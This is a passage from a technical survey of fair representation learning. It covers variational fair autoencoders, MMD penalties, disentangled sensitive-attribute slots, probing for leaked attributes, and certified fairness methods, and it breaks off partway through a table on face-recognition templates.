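No model can score higher than −H(X | A), and any leakage, meaning mutual information between the code and A, lowers this maximum by the same amount. A model that reaches −H(X | A) therefore leaks nothing, and any other model leaks at most the amount by which it falls short. This is weak protection in practice. With two groups of equal size, a code that reveals A completely leaks only log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and a model of images with hundreds of pixels can easily fall short by more than that.

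Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, measured this leakage on images of handwritten digits. They treated the digit as A, so the code should have captured only handwriting style. A classifier could identify the digit from an ordinary VAE's code 97.1% of the time. Giving the digit to the decoder lowered the classifier's accuracy to 84.1%, and giving it to the encoder as well lowered the accuracy to 75.1%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

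### A second layer for the label

Nothing in this lower bound refers to Y. If Y and A are correlated, removing A can also remove much of what the code says about Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a second code, z₂, and made the label part of the model:

1. Draw a label y, and draw z₂ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Draw the main code z from p(z | z₂, y).
3. Draw the features x from p(x | z, a).

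The second code covers the variation in z that the label does not explain. A classifier q(y | z) predicts the label from the main code, and another network, q(z₂ | z, y), infers the second code. For a person with a known label, the lower bound is, apart from a constant,

E[log p(x | z, a)] + E[log p(z | z₂, y) − log q(z | x, a)] − E[KL(q(z₂ | z, y) ‖ p(z₂))].

If the label is missing, the model averages over the possible labels, using the classifier's probabilities as weights. Training also includes the term α · E[log q(y | z)], which rewards the classifier for correct predictions on labelled people. The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward wrong predictions. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (Botros and Tomczak, 2018) gives the correct sign.

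The label layer adds a new way for information about A to leak into Z. The model assumes that Y and A are independent, but in fairness datasets they usually are not. Because p(z | z₂, y) depends on the label and not on the group, it pulls together the codes of everyone with the same label. This favours class-conditional invariance, which leaves Z dependent on A when base rates differ between groups. Louizos and colleagues added a penalty to remove this dependence.

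### Maximum mean discrepancy

Their penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much two samples differ. It applies a function ψ that turns each code into a long list of features, averages each feature within each sample, and takes the squared distance between the two lists of averages. A kernel k(z, z′), which equals the inner product of ψ(z) and ψ(z′), gives the same result without writing out the features:

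MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 · (average k between the groups).

Louizos and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical codes and close to 0 for distant ones. Given unlimited data, the MMD with this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For example, let γ = 1, and suppose the codes in group 0 are −1 and 1, while both codes in group 1 are 0.

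- Within group 0, the average is (1 + 1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴) / 4, or about 0.509.
- Within group 1, it is 1.
- Between the groups, every pair is a distance of 1 apart, so the average is e⁻¹, or about 0.368.

The MMD is 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368, or about 0.77. Both groups have an average code of 0, so a penalty that compared only averages would have missed the difference. Louizos and colleagues make a similar criticism of Zemel's clustering method, which equalises the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. One group's probabilities could still all be 0 or 1 while the other's all lie in between, and a classifier could use that pattern to tell the groups apart.

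The complete VFAE maximises

lower bound − β · MMD(codes of group 0, codes of group 1).

The penalty compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, regardless of label, so it targets marginal invariance. In the bank example, suppose the code is 1 for every repayer and 0 for every defaulter. Repayers have the same code in both groups, and so do defaulters, so class-conditional invariance holds exactly. The MMD is still (0.6 − 0.3)² × (2 − 2e⁻¹), or about 0.11, because 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are repayers. Training would therefore make repayers and defaulters harder to tell apart from their codes, as it does with an adversary that receives only Z.

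To target equality of opportunity, the penalty would compare only people with the favourable label:

MMD(codes with A = 0 and Y = 1, codes with A = 1 and Y = 1).

In this example, the difference between groups among people with Y = 1 is already zero, so the code could keep its information about repayment. Adding the same comparison for Y = 0 would target equalized odds. Louizos and colleagues tested neither version, and small batches would make both harder to train. Their batches had 100 people. On Adult, a batch that size contains about 24 high earners, only about four of them women, so the estimated MMD would be very noisy.

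A small MMD also does not limit the parity gap of later classifiers, whereas Madras and colleagues proved that their adversary's score does. If every code in group 0 is 0 and every code in group 1 is 0.01, the MMD with γ = 1 is only 0.0002, yet a cut-off at 0.005 separates the groups perfectly. The random noise that the encoder adds to each code normally hides such small differences. Louizos and colleagues predicted from a random draw of the code instead of its mean, and found that the noise helped with invariance. A data owner who released the means would lose this protection.

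Comparing all pairs in a batch is slow, so *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (VFAE) approximates the kernel with 500 random cosine functions. For more than two groups, it proposes comparing each group's codes with those of all groups combined. Some later papers, including *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, overlook this extension and describe the VFAE as limited to two groups.

### The original experiments

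Louizos and colleagues tested the VFAE on the three datasets that Zemel and colleagues had used: Adult, credit records of 1,000 people in Germany, and health records of 147,473 patients. They measured the accuracy of the label predictions and the parity gap. They also trained two probes, a logistic regression and a more flexible random forest, to predict A from the codes. They did not report true positive rates, so the results don't directly show whether the VFAE satisfies equality of opportunity.

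On Adult, Zemel's clustering method had both the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gap. However, the random forest could still recover A from its representation, and Louizos and colleagues judged that the VFAE removed more of this information. Zemel's method would have been the better choice for fair income predictions alone, but a data owner who planned to release the representation for unknown uses had a reason to prefer the VFAE, because a later classifier could exploit the remaining information about A.

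The paper's text gives age as the sensitive attribute on Adult, but a plot of the codes labels the groups as men and women. Botros and Tomczak reran the model on the same data splits with sex as the sensitive attribute. In their results, the MMD penalty reduced the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities from 5.4 points to 2.5, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. Always predicting a low income would have been 75% accurate.

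The other two datasets are less informative. On the German data, the probes did no better than chance with any of the methods, although clustering left a larger parity gap. On the health data, the task was to predict whether a patient would spend any time in hospital in the following year. Only 15% did, and every classifier appeared to predict "no" for everyone. Such a classifier has no fairness gap, but it can't identify patients who need care. Both probes recovered some information about age from the version without the MMD penalty, while only the random forest beat chance on the full VFAE.

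The VFAE can also remove a nuisance variable unrelated to fairness. Louizos and colleagues trained it on photographs of 38 people's faces from the Extended Yale B collection, where A was one of five lighting directions and Y was the person's identity. Probes identified the lighting from the original images with about 96% accuracy. On the VFAE's codes, the random forest reached 43.5% and the logistic regression 56.5%. Both scores are much lower, but still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common directions. Accuracy on identity rose from 78% to 85%. Lighting carries little information about identity, so removing it helped, whereas removing sex from Adult also removes information that predicts income.

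In a test on Amazon reviews, A was the type of product (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods) and Y was whether the review was positive. The model learned from labelled reviews of one type and unlabelled reviews of another, then classified the second type. Its accuracy averaged 78.4% over the 12 possible pairs, compared with 76.3% for an adversarial network by Ganin and colleagues, and was higher on nine of them. The probes identified the product type 53% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results show that predictions based on an invariant code can carry over to a new kind of data, provided unlabelled examples of it are available during training. Louizos and colleagues did not measure whether fairness also carries over, since the reviews had no sensitive attribute in the usual sense.

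### Other ways to remove the remaining information

Wang and colleagues replaced the MMD penalty with an adversary that predicts A from the code. Edwards and Storkey had already combined an adversary with an autoencoder, but their decoder did not receive A, so it had to rebuild the input without the information the adversary removed. In the digit experiment, withholding A from the decoder quickly ruined the model's images. When the decoder received the digit, the adversary's accuracy fell almost to chance and the lower bound worsened only slightly. Increasing the weight on the KL term also removed the digit, but it produced blurrier images because the KL term penalises all information in the code. The accuracy figures come from the adversary itself, not a newly trained probe, and the experiment had no label Y to preserve.

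*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) avoids the adversary by minimising an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and A. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives one such bound:

I(Z; A) ≤ −H(X | A) − (average lower bound).

Training can reduce the right-hand side without the exact value of H(X | A), because that term depends only on the data. An upper bound can overstate the leakage but cannot understate it, whereas a weak adversary can miss information about A that remains in the code. The method does not need A after training. Moyer and colleagues report results that match or exceed those of adversarial methods. In their acknowledgements, they credit colleagues with finding an error in the Gaussian approximation and a bug in the evaluation code, so the corrected version is the one to reuse.

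*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* replaces the penalty with a limit that the user sets. Training maximises I(Z; X | A), the useful information in the code, while keeping I(Z; A) below that limit. The method estimates I(Z; A) in two ways. The KL term is a true upper bound, but tightening it also removes useful information. An adversary gives a closer estimate, which is valid only if the adversary is close to optimal. During training, the weight on each limit rises while the model exceeds that limit. One run produced more informative codes than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights. The VFAE is roughly a special case in which the KL term has a fixed weight of 1 and the MMD replaces the adversary.

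This framework also covers equality of opportunity, which corresponds to a limit on I(Z; A | Y = 1), the information that Z carries about A among people with the favourable label. In one experiment on Adult, the method kept separate measures for demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity below 0.1 with a single representation. That limit is looser than it sounds. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the parity gap of any classifier on Z is at most

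√( I(Z; A) / (2 · P(A = 0) · P(A = 1)) ).

About two-thirds of the people in the Adult dataset are men, so a limit of 0.1 rules out only gaps above about 48 percentage points. Actual gaps may be much smaller, because ordinary classifiers aren't designed to discriminate, but a classifier designed to do so could come close to this bound.

Botros and Tomczak changed the prior. A single Gaussian pushes all the codes toward one centre, which can leave part of the second code unused. Their VampPrior is a mixture of K distributions,

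p(z₂) = (1/K) · Σₖ q(z₂ | uₖ),

where the uₖ are artificial inputs that the model learns during training. The codes can then form several clusters. They also fed x directly to the network that infers z₂. Neither change removes A, so they still needed a penalty, and they tried both the MMD and one based on mutual information. The table shows their results on Adult, with sex as A, when the model knew everyone's sex and when it knew the sex of only 5% of people. The gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, in percentage points.

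| Prior | Penalty | Accuracy, A known for all | Gap, A known for all | Accuracy, A known for 5% | Gap, A known for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | None | 82.0% | 5.4 | 84.8% | 11.4 |
| Gaussian | MMD | 81.3% | 2.5 | 81.5% | 8.1 |
| Gaussian | Mutual information | 81.6% | 3.4 | 82.0% | 5.6 |
| VampPrior | None | 81.9% | 7.9 | 84.5% | 10.7 |
| VampPrior | MMD | 82.2% | 3.3 | 81.7% | 6.1 |
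| VampPrior | Mutual information | 82.1% | 2.5 | 82.3% | 4.9 |

The VampPrior slightly improved accuracy whenever there was a penalty, but it increased the gap when there was no penalty and A was known for everyone. When A was mostly missing, the mutual-information penalty worked better than the MMD penalty, which requires group labels. The differences between the penalised models are small, and the published tables don't show how much results vary between runs. The two settings also used different weights on the classifier, so only comparisons within a setting are meaningful.

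The mutual-information penalty does not itself enforce marginal invariance, although the gap shrank in these experiments. It measures I(Z; A | X), the information Z contains about A beyond what X provides. An encoder that copied X unchanged would therefore incur no penalty, however clearly X revealed the person's sex. The penalty may even be counterproductive, because an encoder sometimes needs A to cancel a group difference in X, as the model in Zhang and colleagues' simulation did.

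### FFVAE: separate slots for several attributes

All of these models require the data owner to choose A before training. But a hospital might need a representation that is fair by sex for one task and by age and race together for another. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), which lets users choose A after training. The model collects sensitive information in separate slots instead of deleting it, and users can then remove the slots they choose.

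The encoder receives only x and produces a general code z along with one number bⱼ for each sensitive attribute aⱼ. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z, b)] + α · E[log p(a | b)] − γ · KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) · Πⱼ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b)).

The terms weighted by 1 are the usual reconstruction and KL terms of a VAE. The α term adds an auxiliary classifier for each attribute aⱼ, which receives only that attribute's slot, bⱼ. The classifier converts bⱼ directly into a probability that aⱼ = 1, so it needs no weights. It is trained cooperatively with the main model, like the classifier in an AC-GAN.

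The γ term, called the total correlation, measures how dependent the general code and the slots are on each other. Creager and colleagues estimated it with an adversary. They shuffled each slot separately across the people in a batch, so a shuffled code might combine one person's z with another's sex slot and a third person's age slot. The adversary learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to prevent this. If the best possible adversary can do no better than chance, the parts are independent.

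To make a representation fair by sex, the user deletes the sex slot or replaces it with noise. For fairness across combinations of sex and age, the user deletes both slots. The encoder doesn't need data on anyone's sex or age at this stage, which matters where the law restricts collecting such data.

Deleting a slot guarantees demographic parity only if the slot captures its attribute completely. If the sex slot misclassifies some people, the rest of the code can be independent of the slot and still reveal their sex. The α and γ terms also conflict when attributes are correlated. If age and income group are related in the population, two slots that record them accurately cannot be independent of each other.

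Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on artificial images of white shapes on a black background, with shape and horizontal position deliberately correlated. The task was to predict position without favouring either category of shape. FFVAE removed almost all of the parity gap with very little loss of accuracy. The comparison models, which lacked the auxiliary classifiers or the total-correlation term, could not reduce the gap by more than about 5 percentage points. Raising α, which increases the reward for storing the attribute in its slot, also helped to remove the attribute from the rest of the code, from which a probe then predicted shape less accurately.

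The results on real data were less clear. One task was to predict violent crime in 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The sensitive attributes, which are correlated, were the share of Black residents, their average income, and the share of residents who did not speak English well. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives at a given parity gap, but not for every combination of attributes.

On CelebA, the sensitive labels were "Chubby", "Eyeglasses" and "Male", and the model predicted "Heavy Makeup" for 15 groups and subgroups. Neither FFVAE nor a β-VAE, which puts more weight on the KL term, was better in every case. For people labelled as neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE produced no solution with a small parity gap. The adversary did not scale to these images, so Creager and colleagues switched to a direct statistical estimate of the total correlation. Training the final classifier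 on the mean codes instead of random draws improved accuracy but made the parity gap much larger. This fits the VFAE experiments, where noise in the codes also hid information about A.

FFVAE targets demographic parity, and Creager and colleagues left other criteria and distribution shift to future work. *README* (2020), which introduces a competing method, provides some evidence on equality of opportunity. On CelebA, FFVAE did better on equality of opportunity and equalized odds than an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and FactorVAE, a model that penalises total correlation without using A. The new method beat FFVAE on equality of opportunity by 3.1% to 16.4% across four experiments, at similar accuracy. *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (2022) keeps separate sensitive and non-sensitive codes but replaces the adversary with contrastive learning, which trains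 a model by comparing examples. The paper's reason is that adversarial training often fails to converge.

### Fairness when nobody records the sensitive attribute

FFVAE needs labels for every sensitive attribute during training, but some VAEs try to learn a disentangled representation without any labels. Such a representation stores each underlying factor, such as an object's shape or colour, in a different part of the code. If they succeed, a classifier can ignore the part that holds A even though nobody has identified which part that is. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such codes lead to fairer predictions.

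They proved that even when Y and A are independent, so that a perfect predictor would have no parity gap, the best possible classifier can still violate parity if the data mix the two factors. For example, let Y and A be independent fair coin flips, and let the only observed feature X be 1 if either of them is 1. When X = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is two-thirds, so the best classifier predicts Ŷ = X. Everyone with A = 1 then receives the favourable prediction, compared with half of those with A = 0. Equality of opportunity holds, because everyone with Y = 1 receives Ŷ = 1, but the false positive rate is 100% for A = 1 and 0% for A = 0. No re-encoding of X can fix this without making the predictions less accurate, because X doesn't contain enough information to separate Y from A.

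Locatello and colleagues then used 12,600 VAEs that an earlier study had trained with six methods on seven datasets of simple images. For each VAE, they trained classifiers to predict one factor and treated another as the sensitive attribute. They measured unfairness as the average distance between a classifier's overall distribution of predictions and its distribution for each value of that attribute. This distance reached 15 to 25 percentage points for the worst representations on five of the seven datasets.

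More disentangled representations tended to be fairer on every dataset, by five of the six measures of disentanglement. Part of this was due to accuracy, because disentangled representations also make the factors easier to predict. When Locatello and colleagues compared only representations of similar accuracy, the relationship weakened, and on two of the datasets it disappeared for several measures. Among classifiers trained on different representations, the most accurate was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. A developer without data on A could therefore do better than chance at finding a fairer model by choosing the most accurate one.

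That advice depends on Y and A being independent. When base rates differ between groups, greater accuracy can widen the parity gap, the only gap Locatello and colleagues measured. Their results are also correlations across a particular collection of models, and they warn that another collection might give different correlations.

### Estimating ability for counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) uses a fair VAE to estimate a hidden quantity rather than to supply the classifier's entire input. The task is to predict a number, such as a law student's first-year grade. Counterfactual fairness requires a student's predicted grade to have the same distribution as it would if the student belonged to another racial group. The paper's causal model assumes that each student has an underlying ability V, independent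 of race, and that race and ability together influence test scores and grades. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness means that students of equal ability have the same distribution of predictions in every group.

Their method divides students into bands of similar ability, then adjusts an existing model's predictions so that the groups match within each band. This requires an estimate of ability, V, which can come from a VAE that compresses each student's record into a single number. An ordinary VAE's number also reflects race, so matching students on it does not match them on ability as the model defines it. The fair version adds an MMD penalty on the difference between the groups' distributions of this number.

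The table compares the two versions on the law school data, restricted to Black and white students, and on the neighbourhood crime data that Creager and colleagues used. Each figure is relative to the unadjusted model, which scores 1. The parity measure is the squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions.

| Dataset | Estimate of V | Prediction error | Parity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
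| Law school | Ordinary VAE | 1.003 | 0.716 |
| Law school | Fair VAE | 1.027 | 0.010 |
| Crime | Ordinary VAE | 1.106 | 0.147 |
| Crime | Fair VAE | 1.324 | 0.001 |

The penalty greatly improved parity. In the law school predictions, the adjustment left 72% of the original disparity with the ordinary VAE and 1% with the fair VAE. Prediction error rose by about 2 percentage points on the law school data but by 22 on the crime data. The fair VAE also improved the measure of counterfactual fairness, from 0.29 to 0.01 on the law school data. However, Generali Lince and colleagues calculate that measure using the estimated V, so the two VAEs' scores on it are not directly comparable, as their parity scores are.

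Neither result shows that the code measures ability. The MMD penalty gives V the same distribution in both groups because V is independent of group in the causal model. If unequal schooling has left one group less prepared, the penalty keeps that difference out of the estimate. Whether this is fair depends on whether a grade prediction should take preparation into account. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the causal model and that bias can persist if the estimate of V is poor.

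## Whether the sensitive information is really removed

An invariant representation protects people only if nobody can recover the sensitive attribute A from the code Z. For many models, the main evidence of this is that the adversary used in training failed to predict A. This evidence is weak because the encoder was trained to make that particular adversary fail. A better test is whether a probe, a new classifier that had no part in the training, can predict A from Z.

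### How probes work

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Finish training and freeze the encoder.
2. Encode people whose A is known, and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Train several kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression, a deep network and a nearest-neighbour rule, to predict A from Z.
4. Compare the best test score with chance, and with what the same classifiers achieve on the original features.

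The chance level of accuracy depends on the measure. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so always guessing "man" is right about 67% of the time. Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, for which chance is always 50%. By the argument behind LAFTR, a balanced accuracy of 60% implies that some classifier on Z has a parity gap of 20 percentage points (2 × 60 − 100).

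A failed probe proves much less. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, express this as an inequality:

I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) − (the probe's average log loss),

where H(A) is the entropy of A. Every probe gives a lower bound on the leakage, and a poor probe gives a low one.

An adversary can perform at chance even when Z reveals A completely. Suppose the groups are equally large, everyone in group 1 has the code 0, and group 0 is split evenly between the codes −1 and 1. Logistic regression estimates the probability that A = 1 as 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + b)). Group 0's codes lie symmetrically around 0, so the best weight w is zero and everyone gets a probability of 50%. A probe that can also use z² identifies everyone's group correctly. An adversary limited to logistic regression would therefore perform at chance, and because w is zero, the gradient it passes to the encoder would also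 be zero and would not change the codes.

A more powerful adversary can also fail if the codes change faster than it learns. Suppose the encoder gives everyone in group 0 the code 1 and everyone in group 1 the code −1. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder swaps the codes, and the adversary is wrong about everyone until it learns the new ones. The encoder then swaps them back. Averaged over training, the adversary may be right only half the time, even though the code always reveals everyone's group and a probe trained on the frozen codes would make no mistakes.

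The choice of probe matters just as much in practice. Öztürk and colleagues tested LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use, on the templates (lists of numbers) that a face recognition system stores. Afterwards, logistic regression predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 48.0%, but a network with four hidden layers scored 96.0%, about the same as before LEACE.

### An early warning from text

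Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, compared adversaries with probes on tweets. They trained an encoder to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attribute, A, was the race, gender or age band of the tweet's writer. The race labels came from a model that used location and wording, so they partly measure dialect. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that A was unrelated to the task and chance accuracy was 50%.

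During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% in every experiment. The probes were more accurate, although they had the same architecture and were trained on the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
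| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information about race but very little about gender or age. A probe accuracy of 63.1% means that some classifier on the "cleaned" code has a parity gap of about 26 points.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could not learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

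The encoder failed to hide A even in its own training tweets. Probes trained on one part of those tweets and tested on another still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the failure was not simply overfitting. Rare words may partly explain it, because the encoder had seen them too seldom to neutralise them. The tweets whose authors' race the probes consistently identified contained rarer words.

### A large probe study

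Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, comparing eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, bank marketing, and census income data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because flexible models predicted race there much better than linear models did, which should make race hard to remove.

For each method and dataset, they drew 15 random training/test splits and tried 100 combinations of settings on each. They then retrained the best combination with 11 values of γ in the loss

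(1 − γ) · (prediction loss) + γ · (fairness loss),

from γ = 0 (no fairness term) to γ = 1 (nothing else). This took about 225,000 model fits. For the probes, they used automated machine learning, software that searches over types of classifier and their settings. It made another 110,000 fits, or about 14 for each frozen representation.

| Method | How it limits information about A | Result for the best probe |
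|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Random binary units, penalty on mutual information | Near chance at high γ |
| DetBinaryMI | The same penalty, with rounded values instead of random ones | Near chance at high γ |
| VFAE | Random codes, MMD penalty | Near chance at high γ |
| ICVAE (Moyer and colleagues' method) | Random codes, bound on mutual information | Near chance at high γ |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |
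| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty, no randomness | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |
| NVP | Invertible networks that collect A in one number and delete it | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |
| LFR (Zemel and colleagues' clustering) | Parity across prototypes | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |

The methods' own predictions did not reveal this leakage. Most methods offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity, and the adversarial DebiasClassifier had the best trade-off on COMPAS even though its codes still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier may explain this. When A and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly also tends to have a small parity gap, whatever its input contains.

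The set-up may partly explain some of the failures. The search chose each method's settings with the fairness term switched off, which could hurt adversarial training because it depends on a careful balance between the networks. The clustering method came from a software library that returned the same continuous codes every time, whereas the original 2013 method assigns people to prototypes at random, so the result may not apply to the original.

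Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. If every layer of a network is deterministic and one-to-one, no two different inputs share a code. Someone with unlimited data and computing power could then trace each code back to its input, so

I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

at every layer, and the network has removed nothing. They apply this to networks with tanh or sigmoid activations and unlimited numerical precision. Noise avoids the problem because the same code can come from different inputs, and rounding avoids it by merging nearby inputs.

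The theorem requires more than a one-to-one activation function, because a layer that gives a feature zero weight produces the same code for people who differ only in that feature. But training rarely makes weights exactly zero, and any tiny difference between codes counts as information in the theorem. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that real probes cannot always use such differences. The theorem also doesn't explain every failure. The ReLU activation is not one-to-one, because it turns all negative values into zero, but a ReLU version of the DebiasClassifier did not consistently remove A either. Parikh and colleagues' 2026 study of invariance also found that most methods fail to remove the attribute.

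### Limits on every possible probe

Testing a finite set of probes cannot rule out a better one. Madras and colleagues' bound covers every classifier on Z, but only if one knows the best possible adversary's score. Three later methods calculate or estimate that score.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, use encoders whose output distribution they can calculate. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run backwards, recovering the exact input from the output. Each group has its own flow, f₀ or f₁. If pₐ is the probability density of the features in group a, the density of the codes is

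qₐ(z) = pₐ(fₐ⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂fₐ⁻¹(z)/∂z|,

where the determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around z. The best possible adversary guesses whichever group has the higher density at z. If Δ is the statistical distance between q₀ and q₁, which limits every classifier's parity gap, no probe can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + Δ)/2.

Both flows are one-to-one, but Cerrato and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because it assumes a single encoder for everyone. With two encoders, each code corresponds to one possible person in group 0 and another in group 1. In one example, Balunović and colleagues placed group 0 in clusters around the points (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign. Reversing both signs for everyone in group 1 makes the groups' distributions identical, and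 the first coordinate then predicts the label almost perfectly. Adversarial training rarely found a fair solution in 100 attempts, while the flows found one reliably.

They attacked three adversarial methods on the Adult dataset, using larger networks or simple preprocessing of the codes. The probe columns show how accurately each attacker predicted sex.

| Method | Accuracy on income | Probe of the kind used in training | Stronger probe | Limit for any probe |
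|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | Not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL's codes appeared to hide sex completely when tested with the kind of adversary the method uses, but a slightly different adversary could still predict sex from them. LAFTR's training adversary had only eight hidden units, so a larger one might have predicted the sensitive attribute better. The flows leaked much less, but a limit of 61.1% on adversary accuracy still allows a parity gap of about 22 percentage points.

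The guarantee assumes that the densities p₀ and p₁ are known, but in practice the data owner has to estimate them. Errors in the estimates loosen the limit by an amount that usually can't be calculated. Balunović and colleagues simplified their datasets to make estimation easier. On a set of health records, this reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1% before any fairness training. The encoder also needs each person's A to select the right flow.

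*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids density estimation by allowing only a small number of codes. Its encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells through a series of tests on their features, and everyone in a cell gets the same code. Training selects splits that separate the labels while keeping the groups mixed within each cell.

Suppose there are three cells, containing 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and 40%, 30% and 30% of group 1. Only eight yes-or-no classifiers are possible, and the most unfair ones, such as the one that approves only the first cell, have a parity gap of 10 points. In practice the true shares are unknown, so Jovanović and colleagues estimate them from people whose data was not used to build the tree, and replace the estimates with cautious confidence limits. This gives a certificate, which is an upper limit on the parity gap of every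 classifier on Z that holds with 95% confidence.

The certificate assumes that the people in the sample are drawn independently from the population on which others will use the representation, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. In one test on health records, with age as A, a classifier had a gap of 26.2 points, below the certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same codes, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit.

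Certificates can be much looser than this. On one new prediction task, a classifier with a measured gap of at most 5 points had a certificate of 57 points. Using more data or fewer cells tightens the limits, but using fewer cells also discards more useful information. A six-cell tree on US census data gave a gap of half a point, with an accuracy of 75.1%.

FRG, the method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. It trains a VAE on most of the data, then trains a separate adversary on the frozen codes. It then measures the adversary's parity gap on people held out from both steps and calculates a confidence interval for it. If the whole interval lies within ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".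 It does not try again on the same held-out people, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would pass by luck.

On Adult, health records and California income data, with δ set to 10%, FRG returned a solution in at least 90% of runs, and its encoders exceeded the limit in at most 10% of runs. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε. However, each FRG setting had only 20 runs, and a method that failed 25% of the time would have about a 9% chance of failing no more than twice.

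FRG assumes independent samples from a single population, enough samples for a normal approximation, and an adversary close to the best possible. The last assumption brings back the original problem. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so FRG may release an unfair encoder if the adversary is weak. FARE does not have this weakness, since its limit covers every classifier on the cells.

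All three guarantees depend on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) argues that nobody can guarantee a representation's fairness without access to the data distribution it will be used on. In university admissions, for instance, that distribution may change from one programme or year to the next.

### Noise and split codes

Two methods from 2026 try to separate sensitive information from the rest and then suppress it. *FairNVT* starts from a large pretrained model and trains two small add-ons, one for the task and one for A. It limits the sensitive embedding to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC in every direction. It then joins the noisy embedding to the task embedding and passes both to the final classifier. It adds the noise during both training and use.

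The noise limits how accurately a probe can predict A from the sensitive embedding. Two shortened embeddings are at most 2C apart, so no probe of one noisy copy can have a balanced accuracy above Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This limit is 84% for σ = 1 and 60% for σ = 4. The task embedding gets no noise. Training penalises its similarity to the sensitive embedding, its dependence on A and the parity gap of the final predictions, but these penalties don't guarantee a limit on a probe's accuracy. *FairNVT* reports that attackers became less accurate at predicting A on two collections of face photographs and one of biographies.

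TEMPER removes gender or ethnicity from face recognition templates. Öztürk and colleagues train a VAE with two codes, one for the new template and one for the attribute, much as FFVAE keeps sensitive attributes in separate parts of its code. An auxiliary classifier tries to predict the attribute from the template, and the encoder learns to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The classifier also trains on stored templates from earlier steps, which makes it harder for the encoder to keep the attribute in the template by encoding it in a different form.

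Öztürk and colleagues also trained a variant to test whether chance-level accuracy from a classifier shows that the attribute is gone. The variant's classifier received codes with random noise, while the template was the noiseless average. The classifier's balanced accuracy on gender was at most 51.8%, but a separately trained probe scored at least 62.2%. TEMPER itself applies the classifier to the template.

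The table gives the best score from four kinds of probe, each tested on people not in its training data. The true match rate is the share of pairs from the same person that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs from different people. Among earlier methods with near-chance leakage, FaRM was the best.

| Template | True match rate | Best probe for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 96.0% |
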